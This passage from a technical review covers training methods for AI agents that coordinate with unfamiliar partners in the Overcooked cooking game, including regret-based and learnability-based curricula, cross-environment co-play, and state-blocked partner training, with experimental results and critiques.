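Both estimates of regret depend on what the agent has already experienced. Suppose the best possible score in a kitchen is 200 points, the agent has never scored more than 40 there, and it expects to score 40 again. Its true regret is 160, but its MaxMC estimate is about zero. Both estimates are still in use, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes them as the scores PLR typically uses.

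### MAESTRO: choosing the opponent as well

In a two-player game, the difficulty of a level also depends on the other player. An opponent who is easy to beat on one racetrack may be hard to beat on another. MAESTRO, which Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues introduced in 2023 for competitive games, therefore selects environments and opponents in pairs.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes how MAESTRO trains an agent against frozen copies of itself from earlier in training, each with its own store of environments. MAESTRO favours the opponent whose store contains the environment with the highest estimated regret, then draws the next environment from that store, so the agent practises against opponents in the environments where they give it the most difficulty.

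A similar scheme could suit cooperation, where partners also differ in which kitchens they find difficult. You et al. adapted it to Overcooked but rejected regret as the basis for selection. They argue that regret suits zero-sum games and measures how much reward a suboptimal decision loses, not how well the players coordinate.

### Choosing kitchens by low scores

You et al. generated 6,000 different kitchens, each seven cells by five, and used a path-finding program to discard any unsolvable ones.

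1. The cooperator begins by playing with a copy of itself. After every 375 games, the program adds a frozen copy of the cooperator to a pool of partners.
2. Each partner has a buffer of up to 1,000 kitchens, which keeps the ones where it and the cooperator scored least.
3. For the next game, the program chooses the partner whose buffer contains the lowest score. It then draws a kitchen from that buffer, favouring low scores and kitchens not played recently, or tries a kitchen the cooperator has not seen.
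4. The cooperator learns only from the games in kitchens drawn from a buffer.

The researchers compared this method with MAESTRO, PLR and uniform randomization in five new kitchens, some of which let the cooks work separately while others required close coordination. With a human proxy as partner, their method had the highest average score in every kitchen. PLR also improved in all five when it prioritized low scores instead of estimated regret, so the method's advantage did not come only from its pool of partners.

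They then recruited 20 people, mostly students, to play with the agents. The new method scored highest in four kitchens but not in the hardest one. Participants rated it the most collaborative overall and preferred it most, but in the hardest kitchen they rated all the agents about equally. The evidence for the method is therefore weakest in the kitchen where coordination matters most, although 20 people are too few to rule out a modest advantage there.

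When the researchers paired the artificial agents with one another, their method again did best, and both regret-based methods did worse than uniform randomization. A curriculum that is worse than no curriculum must be selecting the wrong kitchens. The contents of the buffers suggest how. You and colleagues classified all 6,000 kitchens by how much a trained agent and the human proxy scored in them. As training progressed, MAESTRO's buffer filled up with easy kitchens, while theirs filled up with very hard ones. (The second finding is unsurprising, since they defined a hard kitchen as one with a low score and their method stores kitchens with low scores.)

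You et al. acknowledge that selecting low scores also selects cases that are too hard to learn from. Their path-finding check removed impossible kitchens, but it did not filter out partners too weak to learn from. A copy of the cooperator from early in training may cook poorly, which would keep scores low however well the current cooperator plays. They also note that a pool of earlier versions of the cooperator lacks varied strategies.

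### Is regret the wrong signal?

When reward is shared, regret has to account for who the partner is, as Wang and colleagues' cooperative regret does. Suppose the cooperator serves two soups with a beginner and four with a skilled partner. No teammate could serve more than two with the beginner, but the best teammate would serve nine with the skilled partner. A curriculum that selects for low scores would choose the beginner, while one that uses cooperative regret would choose the skilled partner, with whom the cooperator has more room to improve.

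Wang and colleagues also point out that, for a fixed set of partners, minimizing average cooperative regret is the same as maximizing the average score. The best teammate's score doesn't depend on the cooperator, so the cooperator can only reduce the gap by scoring more. The same reasoning applies to a fixed set of kitchens and partners, so shared reward is no reason to reject regret.

You and colleagues' method may have worked because it approximated true regret. If the best achievable score were the same for every kitchen and partner, the cases with the lowest scores would also have the highest regret. This assumption is more plausible for their kitchens, which were all solvable and the same size, than for arbitrary ones. The "regret" that performed badly in their experiments was positive value loss, which does not compare the cooperator with the best possible teammate.

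Regret has a weakness when an agent trains only with a copy of itself. In the game of meeting at one of two goals, an agent that always goes north never misses its copy, so its regret is zero in every layout. No selection of layouts can then reveal that the agent would miss a stranger who goes to the western goal. Calculating regret with a variety of partners would show this, but a pool of the agent's own past copies might not, because they may all go north too.

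### Levels the agent can sometimes solve

The best evidence that the estimates are at fault comes from a study of robot navigation. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether the usual estimates select levels from which an agent can still learn. They measure this by learnability:

$$p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. An agent that always fails gets no successes to learn from, and an agent that always succeeds has no room to improve. Learnability is therefore zero in both cases and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time.

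The researchers compared the estimates with the success rate of a PLR-trained agent on 2,500 levels. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high priority to levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers then examined the levels each method had stored for practice.

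| Method | Average success rate on stored levels | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selection by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

If an agent solved every level 85% of the time, the average learnability would be about 0.13. A figure of 0.01 means the agent almost always solved some of the stored levels and almost never solved the others. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor prediction, since a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't accurately estimate how well it will do.

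Their own method, Sampling for Learnability, regularly tests the current agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest learnability. They drew 10,000 solvable levels and compared agents on the levels where each did worst. Their agents were more reliable there than agents trained with PLR, ACCEL or uniform randomization. The method also performed best when four robots had to reach their goals without colliding, a task in which the older curriculum methods failed to beat uniform randomization.

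The failure rate $1-p$ is close to true regret when every training level is solvable. In that setting, agents trained on levels with high failure rates did as well as those trained on levels chosen for learnability. When the researchers allowed unsolvable levels, choosing by failure rate did poorly because it kept selecting those levels, where true regret is zero.

Low scores in You and colleagues' experiment are much like failure rates here, and both worked when the impossible environments were removed. MAESTRO accumulated easy kitchens, and PLR and ACCEL similarly stored mastered levels. The problem is therefore probably in how these methods estimate regret, not in regret itself. A direct test would be to train a best possible teammate for each partner in a sample of kitchens, calculate cooperative regret from its scores, and use that regret to select practice games.

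You et al. propose learnability as the next alternative to try, but it would need changes to work for cooperation. Rutherford et al. considered only deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. A game of Overcooked ends with a score, so a designer would have to set a target for success, such as two soups, or measure how much the score varies between attempts, as Rutherford et al. suggest.

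Partners also add variation. Suppose a partner cooks well in half of its games and stands in the only doorway throughout the other half. Even a perfect cooperator would succeed half the time, so learnability would be at its maximum even though the cooperator had nothing left to learn. Cooperative regret would be zero, because no teammate could do better.

### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

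Ruhdorfer and colleagues' benchmark, on which retrained CEC agents scored almost nothing, was a harder test of the older curriculum methods. A program can place walls, pots, onions, plates, serving points and cooks anywhere on the grid, with one or two objects of each kind. About a quarter of randomly generated kitchens are unsolvable, and the benchmark relies on the curriculum to avoid them.

The researchers trained agents by self-play for about 400 million steps, with five random seeds for each method. They tried two main kinds of neural network, a conventional one and a "mixture of experts" that divides its processing among several smaller networks. They used a version of PAIRED that trains with a population of students. For an upper limit, they also trained agents directly on the five standard kitchens used in the test. The table gives the average points per game in those kitchens.

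| Training | Conventional network | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 2.84 | 4.21 |
| PLR | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| ACCEL | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| PAIRED | 0.52 | 13.12 |
| Training on the test kitchens | 204.44 | 216.76 |

Even with the best curriculum, agents produced less than one soup (20 points) per game, while agents trained in the test kitchens produced nearly 11 soups. The agents trained in the test kitchens needed only half as many training steps, so neither the network nor the amount of practice explains the gap.

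PAIRED's lead also depended on the network and the kitchens. With the conventional network, PAIRED did worse than uniform randomization. In the 32 kitchens where the retrained CEC agents had failed, PAIRED agents with the better network averaged more than uniformly trained ones (19.9 against 13.1), but they did worse in the most spacious kitchens and in both groups of narrow ones. Results varied widely within each group.

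Working with unfamiliar partners was no easier. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested PAIRED agents with populations of FCP partners trained in each standard kitchen. In Cramped Room, PAIRED agents averaged 72 points with these partners, but a player choosing actions at random averaged 66, so the partners evidently did most of the cooking. PAIRED agents were clearly better than the random player only in Asymmetric Advantages (46 points against 7), where each cook can make soup alone.

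The researchers mapped where the PAIRED agents walked in their best and worst kitchens to find out what went wrong. The agents averaged up to 84 points in some new kitchens but delivered few or no soups in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects. They also failed to transfer a strategy to mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a kitchen, even though these required the same teamwork.

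This is partly because curricula tended to settle on simple, open kitchens, where agents could succeed without coordinating closely. Rewarding a generator for regret does not particularly favor kitchens that require coordination, since a kitchen where one cook does all the work can produce just as large a performance gap between two agents as one where the cooks must hand items over.

### Why the ranking differs from that in mazes

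PLR outperformed PAIRED in mazes but did worse than PAIRED in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. Ruhdorfer and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of kitchens. A random maze needs only a route to the goal, and a program that generates enough mazes will produce some useful ones. A useful kitchen needs several kinds of object, suitably placed and within reach, and the agent earns no points until it completes a long sequence of steps. PLR can only choose among randomly generated kitchens, whereas PAIRED's generator can learn where to place objects. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2021 that random search might fail in more complex environments, and that no curriculum can prepare an agent for a test that its training levels do not resemble.

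This explanation accounts for PAIRED's lead over PLR, but not for why PLR and ACCEL did worse than uniform randomization, which used the same random generator. The likely cause is again the estimate of regret. Both methods used MaxMC, which compares the score the agent expects with its best score so far. If an agent has never served a soup in a kitchen, its best score there is almost no guide to what is possible, and useful kitchens may rank no higher than impossible ones. PLR and ACCEL would then train mostly on poorly chosen kitchens, while uniform randomization at least kept supplying new ones. PAIRED avoids this error by comparing two agents, but training them and the generator takes more computing.

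Uniform randomization can work much better in Overcooked than these results suggest. McKee and colleagues' agents, which trained on 1,000 generated kitchens without a curriculum, kept 82% of their score in new kitchens from the same generator. The low scores in the challenge may therefore be due more to its training kitchens, many of which were impossible to solve or unlike the test kitchens, than to how the methods chose among them. Running the same methods with a generator that produces only solvable kitchens would show how much a curriculum can add.

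## Combining varied environments with varied partners

An agent that will meet unfamiliar people in unfamiliar kitchens could train with both the kitchen and the partner changing from game to game. Jha and colleagues tried this in the CEC study, and it made their agents much worse. They kept the generated kitchens but replaced the agent's usual partner, a copy of itself, with E3T's noisy partner, set to act at random half the time. In cross-play on the five standard kitchens, the combined agents averaged 28.2 points, or between one and two soups a game, the lowest score of any method in the study. Ordinary CEC averaged 130.5.

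Jha and colleagues suggest that the noisy partner made training more erratic, and that because the kitchens also changed, the agent probably needed a larger network and more training. They tested neither remedy. As evidence, they report that after 2 billion steps, the combined agents earned about half as much reward in training as ordinary CEC agents. This is weak evidence of poor learning, because a team in which one cook wastes half of its moves will serve fewer soups no matter how well the other has learned. The low cross-play score is better evidence that something went wrong.

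The amount of noise may also have been unsuitable for some kitchens. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2025) reports that E3T's share of random actions was set separately for each kitchen, at half in four of the standard kitchens and zero in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone. About a fifth of CEC's training kitchens have the same dividing wall as Forced Coordination, yet the combined agents always trained with a partner whose actions were half random.

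### Cross-environment co-play

Zhang and colleagues replace the random noise with trained partners. Their method is called cross-environment co-play (CECP).

1. Train eight agents by self-play across the generated kitchens, each from a different random seed. These are ordinary CEC agents.
2. Freeze six of them, and add copies saved early, midway and late in their training, as in Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). Keep the other two agents for testing.
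3. Train a new cooperator with these frozen partners. Both the kitchen and the partner vary during its training.

If $P_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the pool of partners trained across the distribution of kitchens $\mathcal{M}$, the cooperator learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; \pi_p \sim P_{\mathcal{M}}}\big[S(\pi_p, \pi_C, m)\big]$$

This averages over partners, as population-based training does, and over kitchens, as CEC does. An FCP partner is useless outside the kitchen it trained in, but fully trained CEC agents can cook in any kitchen the generator produces, so a single pool of them can supply partners for every kitchen.

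The cooperator also has to predict what will happen next. A recurrent network summarizes the game so far, $\tau_{0:t}$, as a list of numbers, $z_t$. The policy chooses the cooperator's action $b_t$ on the basis of $z_t$, and a separate part of the network uses $z_t$ and $b_t$ to predict the next state. The prediction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, b_t)\big]$$

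where $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to the state that followed. Training maximizes the average score minus $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task.

The network receives the cooperator's action but not the partner's action $a_t$, although the next state depends on both. The true probability of a next state $s'$ is

$$\Pr(s' \mid \tau_{0:t}, b_t) = \sum_a \Pr(a_t = a \mid \tau_{0:t})\; T(s' \mid s_t, a, b_t)$$

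The rules of the game, $T$, are the same in every kitchen and involve no chance. Once the network has learned them, the only uncertainty left is what the partner will do. If the partner is about to put an onion in a pot, for example, the network can predict the extra onion only by anticipating that action.

Suppose each of the partner's six possible actions would lead to a different state, and the partner takes one of them 90% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. A network that predicts the result of each action correctly but assigns equal probability to all six has an average loss of $\ln 6$, about 1.79. A network that has also learned how often the partner takes each action has a loss of about 0.49. Training therefore pushes $z_t$ to retain whatever in the game so far helps to predict the partner. Unlike in E3T, the prediction is not an input to the policy and affects it only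 by shaping $z_t$.

### The foraging test

Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP on a cooperative foraging task modelled on neuroscience experiments. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers placed the goals at random during training and held out some goal positions and some partners for the test.

Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and FCP agents, which had trained with the goals in fixed places, failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped with new goal positions but earned less when the partner was new. They earned about half as much as CECP agents when both the partner and the goal positions were new.

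Zhang and colleagues do not identify the rules their CEC agents learned, but rules such as "go to the northern goal" and "go to the western goal" would produce this pattern of scores. The agents could evidently do the task in new layouts, since they succeeded there with familiar partners. CECP agents still did somewhat better with copies of themselves than with agents from other training runs, though the gap was smaller than for CEC.

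### Overcooked, with artificial partners and with people

In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues compared CECP with CEC, self-play and four methods that train a cooperator with a pool of partners in one kitchen: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE. CECP had the highest average cross-play score on the five standard kitchens, even though all the other methods except CEC had trained in those exact kitchens. It also outscored CEC in 100 newly generated kitchens, and it did better than the other methods when paired with human proxies trained to imitate recorded play.

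The cross-play comparison may make CECP look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues describe only one pool of partners. If all their cooperators trained with that pool, they adapted to the same six agents and are probably more compatible with one another than agents trained with separate partners would be. The tests with human proxies and with people avoid this problem.

For the human study, the researchers recruited 73 people online and assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each participant played one 200-step game with an agent from each method except self-play, in random order. Across the two kitchens, teams with a CECP agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other type of agent. Participants also rated CECP agents the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

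This is the best evidence so far that varying both kitchens and partners helps agents cooperate with people, and it improves on CEC's human study, where E3T scored higher than CEC. However, Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T, and nobody has yet compared it with CECP in play with people, so it's unclear which is the better partner in a kitchen that E3T has trained in.

CECP also takes seven times as much training as a single CEC agent. Each agent trains for 3 billion steps, so six partners and one cooperator need 21 billion. CEC agents were still improving when their training ended, so some of CECP's advantage might disappear if CEC also trained for 21 billion steps. But the extra training would not help with a convention that already works in every kitchen.

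### What the prediction task contributes

When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, CECP's cross-play scores were clearly lower throughout training. Prediction therefore helps an agent that trains with varied partners and kitchens, and its absence may be one reason simpler combinations do badly.

However, CECP differs from CEC in both its pool of partners and its prediction task. The researchers did not report results for a CEC agent that trains with its own copy and also predicts the next state, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement comes from the partners.

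CECP agents learn to anticipate their partners. Zhang and colleagues compared the partner's position in each predicted state with its current position to work out which movement the agent expected. The predictions were correct much more often than chance, both for artificial partners and for the people in the study, whose games the agents had never trained on. The agents predicted people more accurately in games with higher scores. The researchers take this to mean that skilled players are easier to predict, but scores could also be higher because the agent happened to predict its partner well.

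The agents also appear to infer their partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from $z_t$ whether a partner was an early, middle or late copy. Its accuracy was above chance and improved as the game went on. In games with people, the participants it labelled as late copies had, on average, reported the most experience with Overcooked. The relationship was weak, and self-reported experience is a rough measure of skill.

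A situation in Coordination Ring shows how an agent might use this information. The agent is holding an onion, and a soup needs three. The upper pot has two onions, and the right pot, which is nearer, has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot, where the partner will probably add the third. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the upper pot and completes that soup itself.

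To check that this was not an isolated case, the researchers recorded 8,000 games and selected situations that occurred with partners of all three levels. They measured the mutual information between the agent's action and the partner's level, which is zero if knowing the level does not help predict the action. The mutual information was higher than in randomly shuffled data for every agent in every standard kitchen (p < .001).

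It is less certain that the prediction task produces this ability, since the agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained with varied partners developed a comparable one without that task. The CEC agent whose memory showed no similar pattern had neither varied partners nor the prediction task, so the lack of either could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that $z_t$ captures a broad level of skill more than a particular partner's intentions. They did not test whether $z_t$ distinguishes two equally skilled partners who prefer to circle in opposite directions, which would show more directly whether the agent recognizes conventions.

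### A pool with ordinary variety

CECP's partners are not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by the Jensen–Shannon divergence within each pool of eight partners and between the two most similar partners in each pool.

| Pool | Average divergence of the whole pool | Lowest divergence between any two members in any kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| FCP | 0.309 | 0.067 |
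| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

By the first measure, CECP's pool is the least varied of the four. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the second measure, on which CECP ranks first, and suggest that the members of the MEP and CoMeDi pools sometimes converge on a few conventions. In Forced Coordination, for example, two MEP partners were almost identical. But CECP's lead comes from only two of the five kitchens. In the other three, Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, its two most similar partners were more alike than the two most similar partners in any other pool.

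More variety within each kitchen therefore can't explain CECP's success. It more likely succeeds because its partners differ by an ordinary amount in each of a huge number of kitchens. The cooperator cannot learn a separate response to each partner in each kitchen, so it has to learn a more general way to read a partner. The pool of partners is still small, and Zhang and colleagues expect that more varied partners or a broader range of kitchens would improve the results.

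### Blocking states instead of changing the kitchen

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), which creates different practice partners for a single kitchen by deducting points when a partner enters certain states. A penalty for being in the passage above a counter, for instance, gives the partner a reason to go round the other way. The researchers call each set of penalties a virtual environment because the partner behaves as if part of the kitchen were closed, although the kitchen itself does not change.

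If $B$ is the set of blocked states, the partner trains on the reward

$$\tilde{R}(s_t, a_t, b_t) = R(s_t, a_t, b_t) - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} \in B]$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty and the last factor is 1 if the next state is blocked and 0 otherwise. In practice, Kang and colleagues use a smoother penalty that grows as the partner gets closer to a blocked state. One network, $\tilde{\pi}_B$, receives the list of blocked states as an input and learns by self-play to work around them, so it can act as many different partners. The cooperator plays half of its games with this network and half with a copy of itself:

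$$\max_{\pi_C}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{B}\big[S(\tilde{\pi}_B, \pi_C, m_0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,S(\pi_C, \pi_C, m_0)$$

The cooperator's score $S$ uses the ordinary reward, and the cooperator does not observe which states are blocked for its partner. Blocking some states, such as those in which a cook picks up a plate, would make the partner useless. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state lowers the partner's expected reward, and gradually blocks the most damaging states less often.

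SBC is closer to Hidden-Utility Self-Play than to CEC, although it is described in terms of environments. SBC and Hidden-Utility Self-Play both give the practice partner private preferences and leave the cooperator in the same kitchen. Kang and colleagues also borrow E3T's random actions and its prediction of the partner's next action. When they removed the blocked partners, leaving little more than E3T, the average cross-play score over five kitchens fell from 279 to 126.

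SBC's most striking result comes from Multi-Destination Spread, a game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each occupy a different goal. There are $4! = 24$ ways to assign the agents to the goals. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 points with copies of themselves and 77 in cross-play. SBC agents scored 982 with copies of themselves and 957 in cross-play, where the best of the other methods, FCP, scored 236. Kang and colleagues left CEC out of the comparison because it requires changing the environment.

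They did include CEC in Overcooked. The table gives the average points with a copy of the agent, followed by the cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Self-play | CEC | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 283 / 251 | 500 / 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |
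| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |

SBC beat CEC in cross-play in every kitchen, by a wide margin in all but Cramped Room. CEC also did worse than FCP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, averaging 156 points to FCP's 224. This contradicts the result of Jha and colleagues, whose CEC agents outscored FCP agents in cross-play.

The comparison favours SBC in two ways. Each SBC agent trained in the kitchen where it was tested, and the researchers used results from the same kitchens to choose the penalty size and number of blocked states for each one. It's also unclear how they trained CEC. They used Jha and colleagues' program but list the number of generated environments as five. This could refer to the five wall patterns, which would match the original study, or it could mean that the agents trained in only five kitchens, which would make this a much weaker version of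 CEC.

Forty people then played with agents from seven methods in all five standard kitchens, for 35 one-minute games each. SBC teams scored highest in every kitchen (p < .001). SBC agents also had the fewest collisions per soup delivered, and participants rated them highest for coordination. Collisions per soup is a better measure than the raw count used in the CEC study.

SBC trained for 30 million steps in each kitchen, compared with 3 billion for CEC across all of them. On the researchers' computers, SBC took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes per kitchen, while CEC took 44 hours 15 minutes in total. SBC therefore takes less total training time for up to 18 kitchens, not counting the time spent choosing its settings. This makes it the more attractive method for a robot that will work in one known kitchen, but it is unsuitable for a robot that has to work in a kitchen it has never seen,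 because the designer must train it there first.

### Choosing kitchens and partners together

Ruhdorfer and colleagues called for a joint curriculum over partners and environments in their work on the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. Their later method, Unsupervised Partner Design, provides one. Its generator makes partners the way E3T does, but draws the random share $\varepsilon$ separately for each partner, from between 0 and 1. The random part may also be biased, for example toward moving left or standing still.

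The program plays ten games with each candidate partner and uses the variance of the scores as a measure of learnability. The cooperator then trains with the candidates that have the highest variance, and the program regularly replaces them with new ones.

In single kitchens, this process chose less random partners for Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination than for the two easier kitchens. This fits the suspicion that a fixed half-random partner was wrong for some of Jha and colleagues' kitchens. The selected partners also tended to favour one direction early in training and the opposite direction later. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suspect that partners who violate the cooperator's expectations make scores more variable, so the curriculum selects them even though no one has specified which conventions exist.

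The joint version draws a random kitchen along with each partner. Because some kitchens allow much higher scores than others, it divides the variance by the square of the average score. This changes which games the curriculum favours. If a team either serves one soup, with probability $p$, or serves none, the selection score is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This is 1 when the team succeeds in half its games, where plain variance peaks, and 9 when it succeeds in one game out of ten. The joint score therefore favours combinations in which the team rarely succeeds.

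Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps on a small version of the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, with random 5 × 5 kitchens, some of them unsolvable. They tested the agents in held-out kitchens with partners that included planning programs, cooks that did only one job, and agents that moved at random.

| Training | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
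|---|---|---|---|
| Random kitchens, copy as partner (CEC) | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 |
| Random kitchens, random choice of partners | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 |
| Kitchens selected for learnability, half-random partner | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 |
| Kitchens and partners selected together | 97.0 | 60.0 | 17.1 |

The first two rows nearly isolate the effect of adding varied partners to varied kitchens. The average score roughly doubled, from about 24 points to 50, and selecting kitchens and partners together raised it to about 59. Partner variation evidently mattered more here than the curriculum. In Forced Coordination, however, random partners lowered the score, and even the best method averaged less than one soup a game.

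Training with noisy partners helped in this experiment but led to very poor results in Jha and colleagues', probably in part because the tests differed. Jha and colleagues tested their agents with competent agents from other training runs, while Ruhdorfer and colleagues' test partners included several that behaved erratically or did only part of the job. Practice with erratic partners is more useful when the test includes partners like these.

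The researchers also ran a study with 12 people, in which agents trained with the partner curriculum scored higher than those trained with self-play, MEP or E3T. Each agent had trained in a single kitchen, so the study did not test the joint curriculum. The 2026 conference version adds tests in a foraging game and again reports strong results.

### Which conventions survive varied environments

Jha and colleagues' proposal to replace varied partners with varied environments assumes that agents from independent training runs will learn compatible rules. Kang and colleagues' figures partly support this assumption. Leaving aside Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone, self-play agents kept only 30% of their score when they moved from a copy of themselves to a new partner, while CEC agents kept 85%. The CEC agents also scored more than the self-play agents with new partners in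 all four kitchens. Their smaller drop is therefore not just a result of scoring less with copies, which left them less to lose from poor coordination.

The foraging results show that varied environments don't remove a convention that works in every layout. Conventions survived in Overcooked too. In one position in Counter Circuit, some of the CEC agents in Zhang and colleagues' pool preferred to carry an onion to the left, while others preferred to move up and use the pot above. CECP uses such differences in training. If varied environments had removed all arbitrary conventions, the partners in a pool of CEC agents would have differed in skill but little else.

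Multi-Destination Spread would be a good test of the premise's limits. All four agents start on the same cell, so each goal is equally far from all of them. Moving the goals between episodes would not make any of the 24 assignments better than the others, and a rule such as "agent 1 takes the northernmost goal" would work every time. CEC agents trained this way could succeed in cross-play only if they learned to watch one another and choose a free goal, or if separate runs happened to settle on the same assignment. Starting the agents in different places would often make one assignment quicker than the rest. High cross-play scores with separate starting places but low scores with a shared one would show that varied environments help mainly by breaking ties, and that agents still need varied partners to handle the ties that remain.

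## What success in Overcooked shows

An agent that scores well with a stranger may have learned to cooperate, or it may only have practiced enough to handle the situations that strangers create. This matters for environment randomization because practice in many kitchens broadens an agent's experience even if it teaches the agent nothing about partners.

### Unfamiliar situations

Gessler and colleagues argue that unfamiliar situations cause most failures with new partners in the original game. They illustrate the idea with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, an odd-numbered one for one animal and an even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, and the pair gains or loses 10 points depending on his guess.

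Alice and Bob don't need a convention, because any button Alice presses shows Bob the answer. Yet when ten pairs trained by self-play swapped partners, the new pairs did badly, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues played Overcooked with the agents from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study in Cramped Room, the easiest layout. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, although they still had everything they needed to make soup.

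To measure how much this matters, the researchers trained ten agents by self-play from a wide range of starting situations. They first paired the agents with one another and saved every tenth state of those games. Each agent then practised with a copy of itself, starting each game from one of the saved states. They refreshed the collection of states ten times during training and kept total training the same as for ordinary self-play. The table gives the results for the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with new partners.

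| Kitchen | Cross-play, usual start | Cross-play, varied starts | Remaining gap to self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 44 |

No pair failed completely after training with varied starts, but in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, agents still lost about a quarter of their score when they moved from a copy of themselves to a new partner. These are also the two kitchens with a loop, where agents can try to walk in opposite directions. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, which is too strong for these two kitchens given the drop in score.

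The experiment also gave the agents some information about their future partners. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested, so an agent that walked clockwise had practised in situations created by agents that walked anticlockwise. Collecting the states from one group of agents and testing with another would remove this advantage.

*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling Overcooked a suitable test because both players see everything, so any difficulty in coordinating must come from the partner's behaviour. But a partner can cause difficulty just by leaving a plate in an unusual place, and an agent that fails for that reason needs broader experience more than social skill.

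### When players know different things

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that familiarity with the kitchen would not be enough to succeed. Each cook sees only its surroundings, and the game draws a recipe at random. In the new test kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe to make. They built a small and a large version of each of three kinds of kitchen.

- In the "grounded coordination" kitchens, the informed cook can pay a few points to press a button that displays the recipe to its partner.
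- In the "test-time protocol" kitchens there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play.
- In the "demo cook" kitchens they have neither, and the informed cook can only demonstrate the recipe by putting the right ingredients in the pot.

The table gives average scores for the small versions, first with a copy and then in cross-play. Scores can be negative because players lose points for pressing the button and for wrong deliveries.

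| Training | Grounded coordination | Test-time protocol | Demo cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Self-play agents invented private signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, to avoid the penalty for pressing the button. With a stranger, the agents stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. Training from varied starts helped only a little in the first two kitchens, because practicing its own signals can't teach an agent what a stranger means by putting an onion on the counter.

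In the demo kitchen, by contrast, varied starts tripled the cross-play score, though they raised it only from 40 to 60 in the larger version. Hiding information therefore does not ensure that a game tests only coordination.

No one appears to have tested CEC or CECP on this benchmark, where Chirra and colleagues' language-model policies hold the record. Zhang and colleagues leave such benchmarks to future work.

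### Separating experience from cooperation

The CEC results fit the idea that varied kitchens mainly broaden the agents' experience. CEC agents still form their own conventions, but they apparently cope better when a partner doesn't follow those conventions. Broad experience was evidently not enough in the foraging game, where the agents had to agree on an arbitrary choice of goal.

A direct test would need four groups of agents with the same network and the same amount of training:

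| | Usual starting state | Varied mid-game states |
|---|---|---|
| **One kitchen** | Ordinary self-play | Wider experience of one kitchen |
| **Many kitchens** | CEC | Wider experience of many kitchens |

A program should generate the mid-game states by placing cooks, ingredients and half-filled pots at random, so that the states carry no information about the test partners. All four groups should also train in the test kitchen, or the single-kitchen agents would have an advantage there. Experimenters would then pair every agent with unfamiliar partners trained by several methods.

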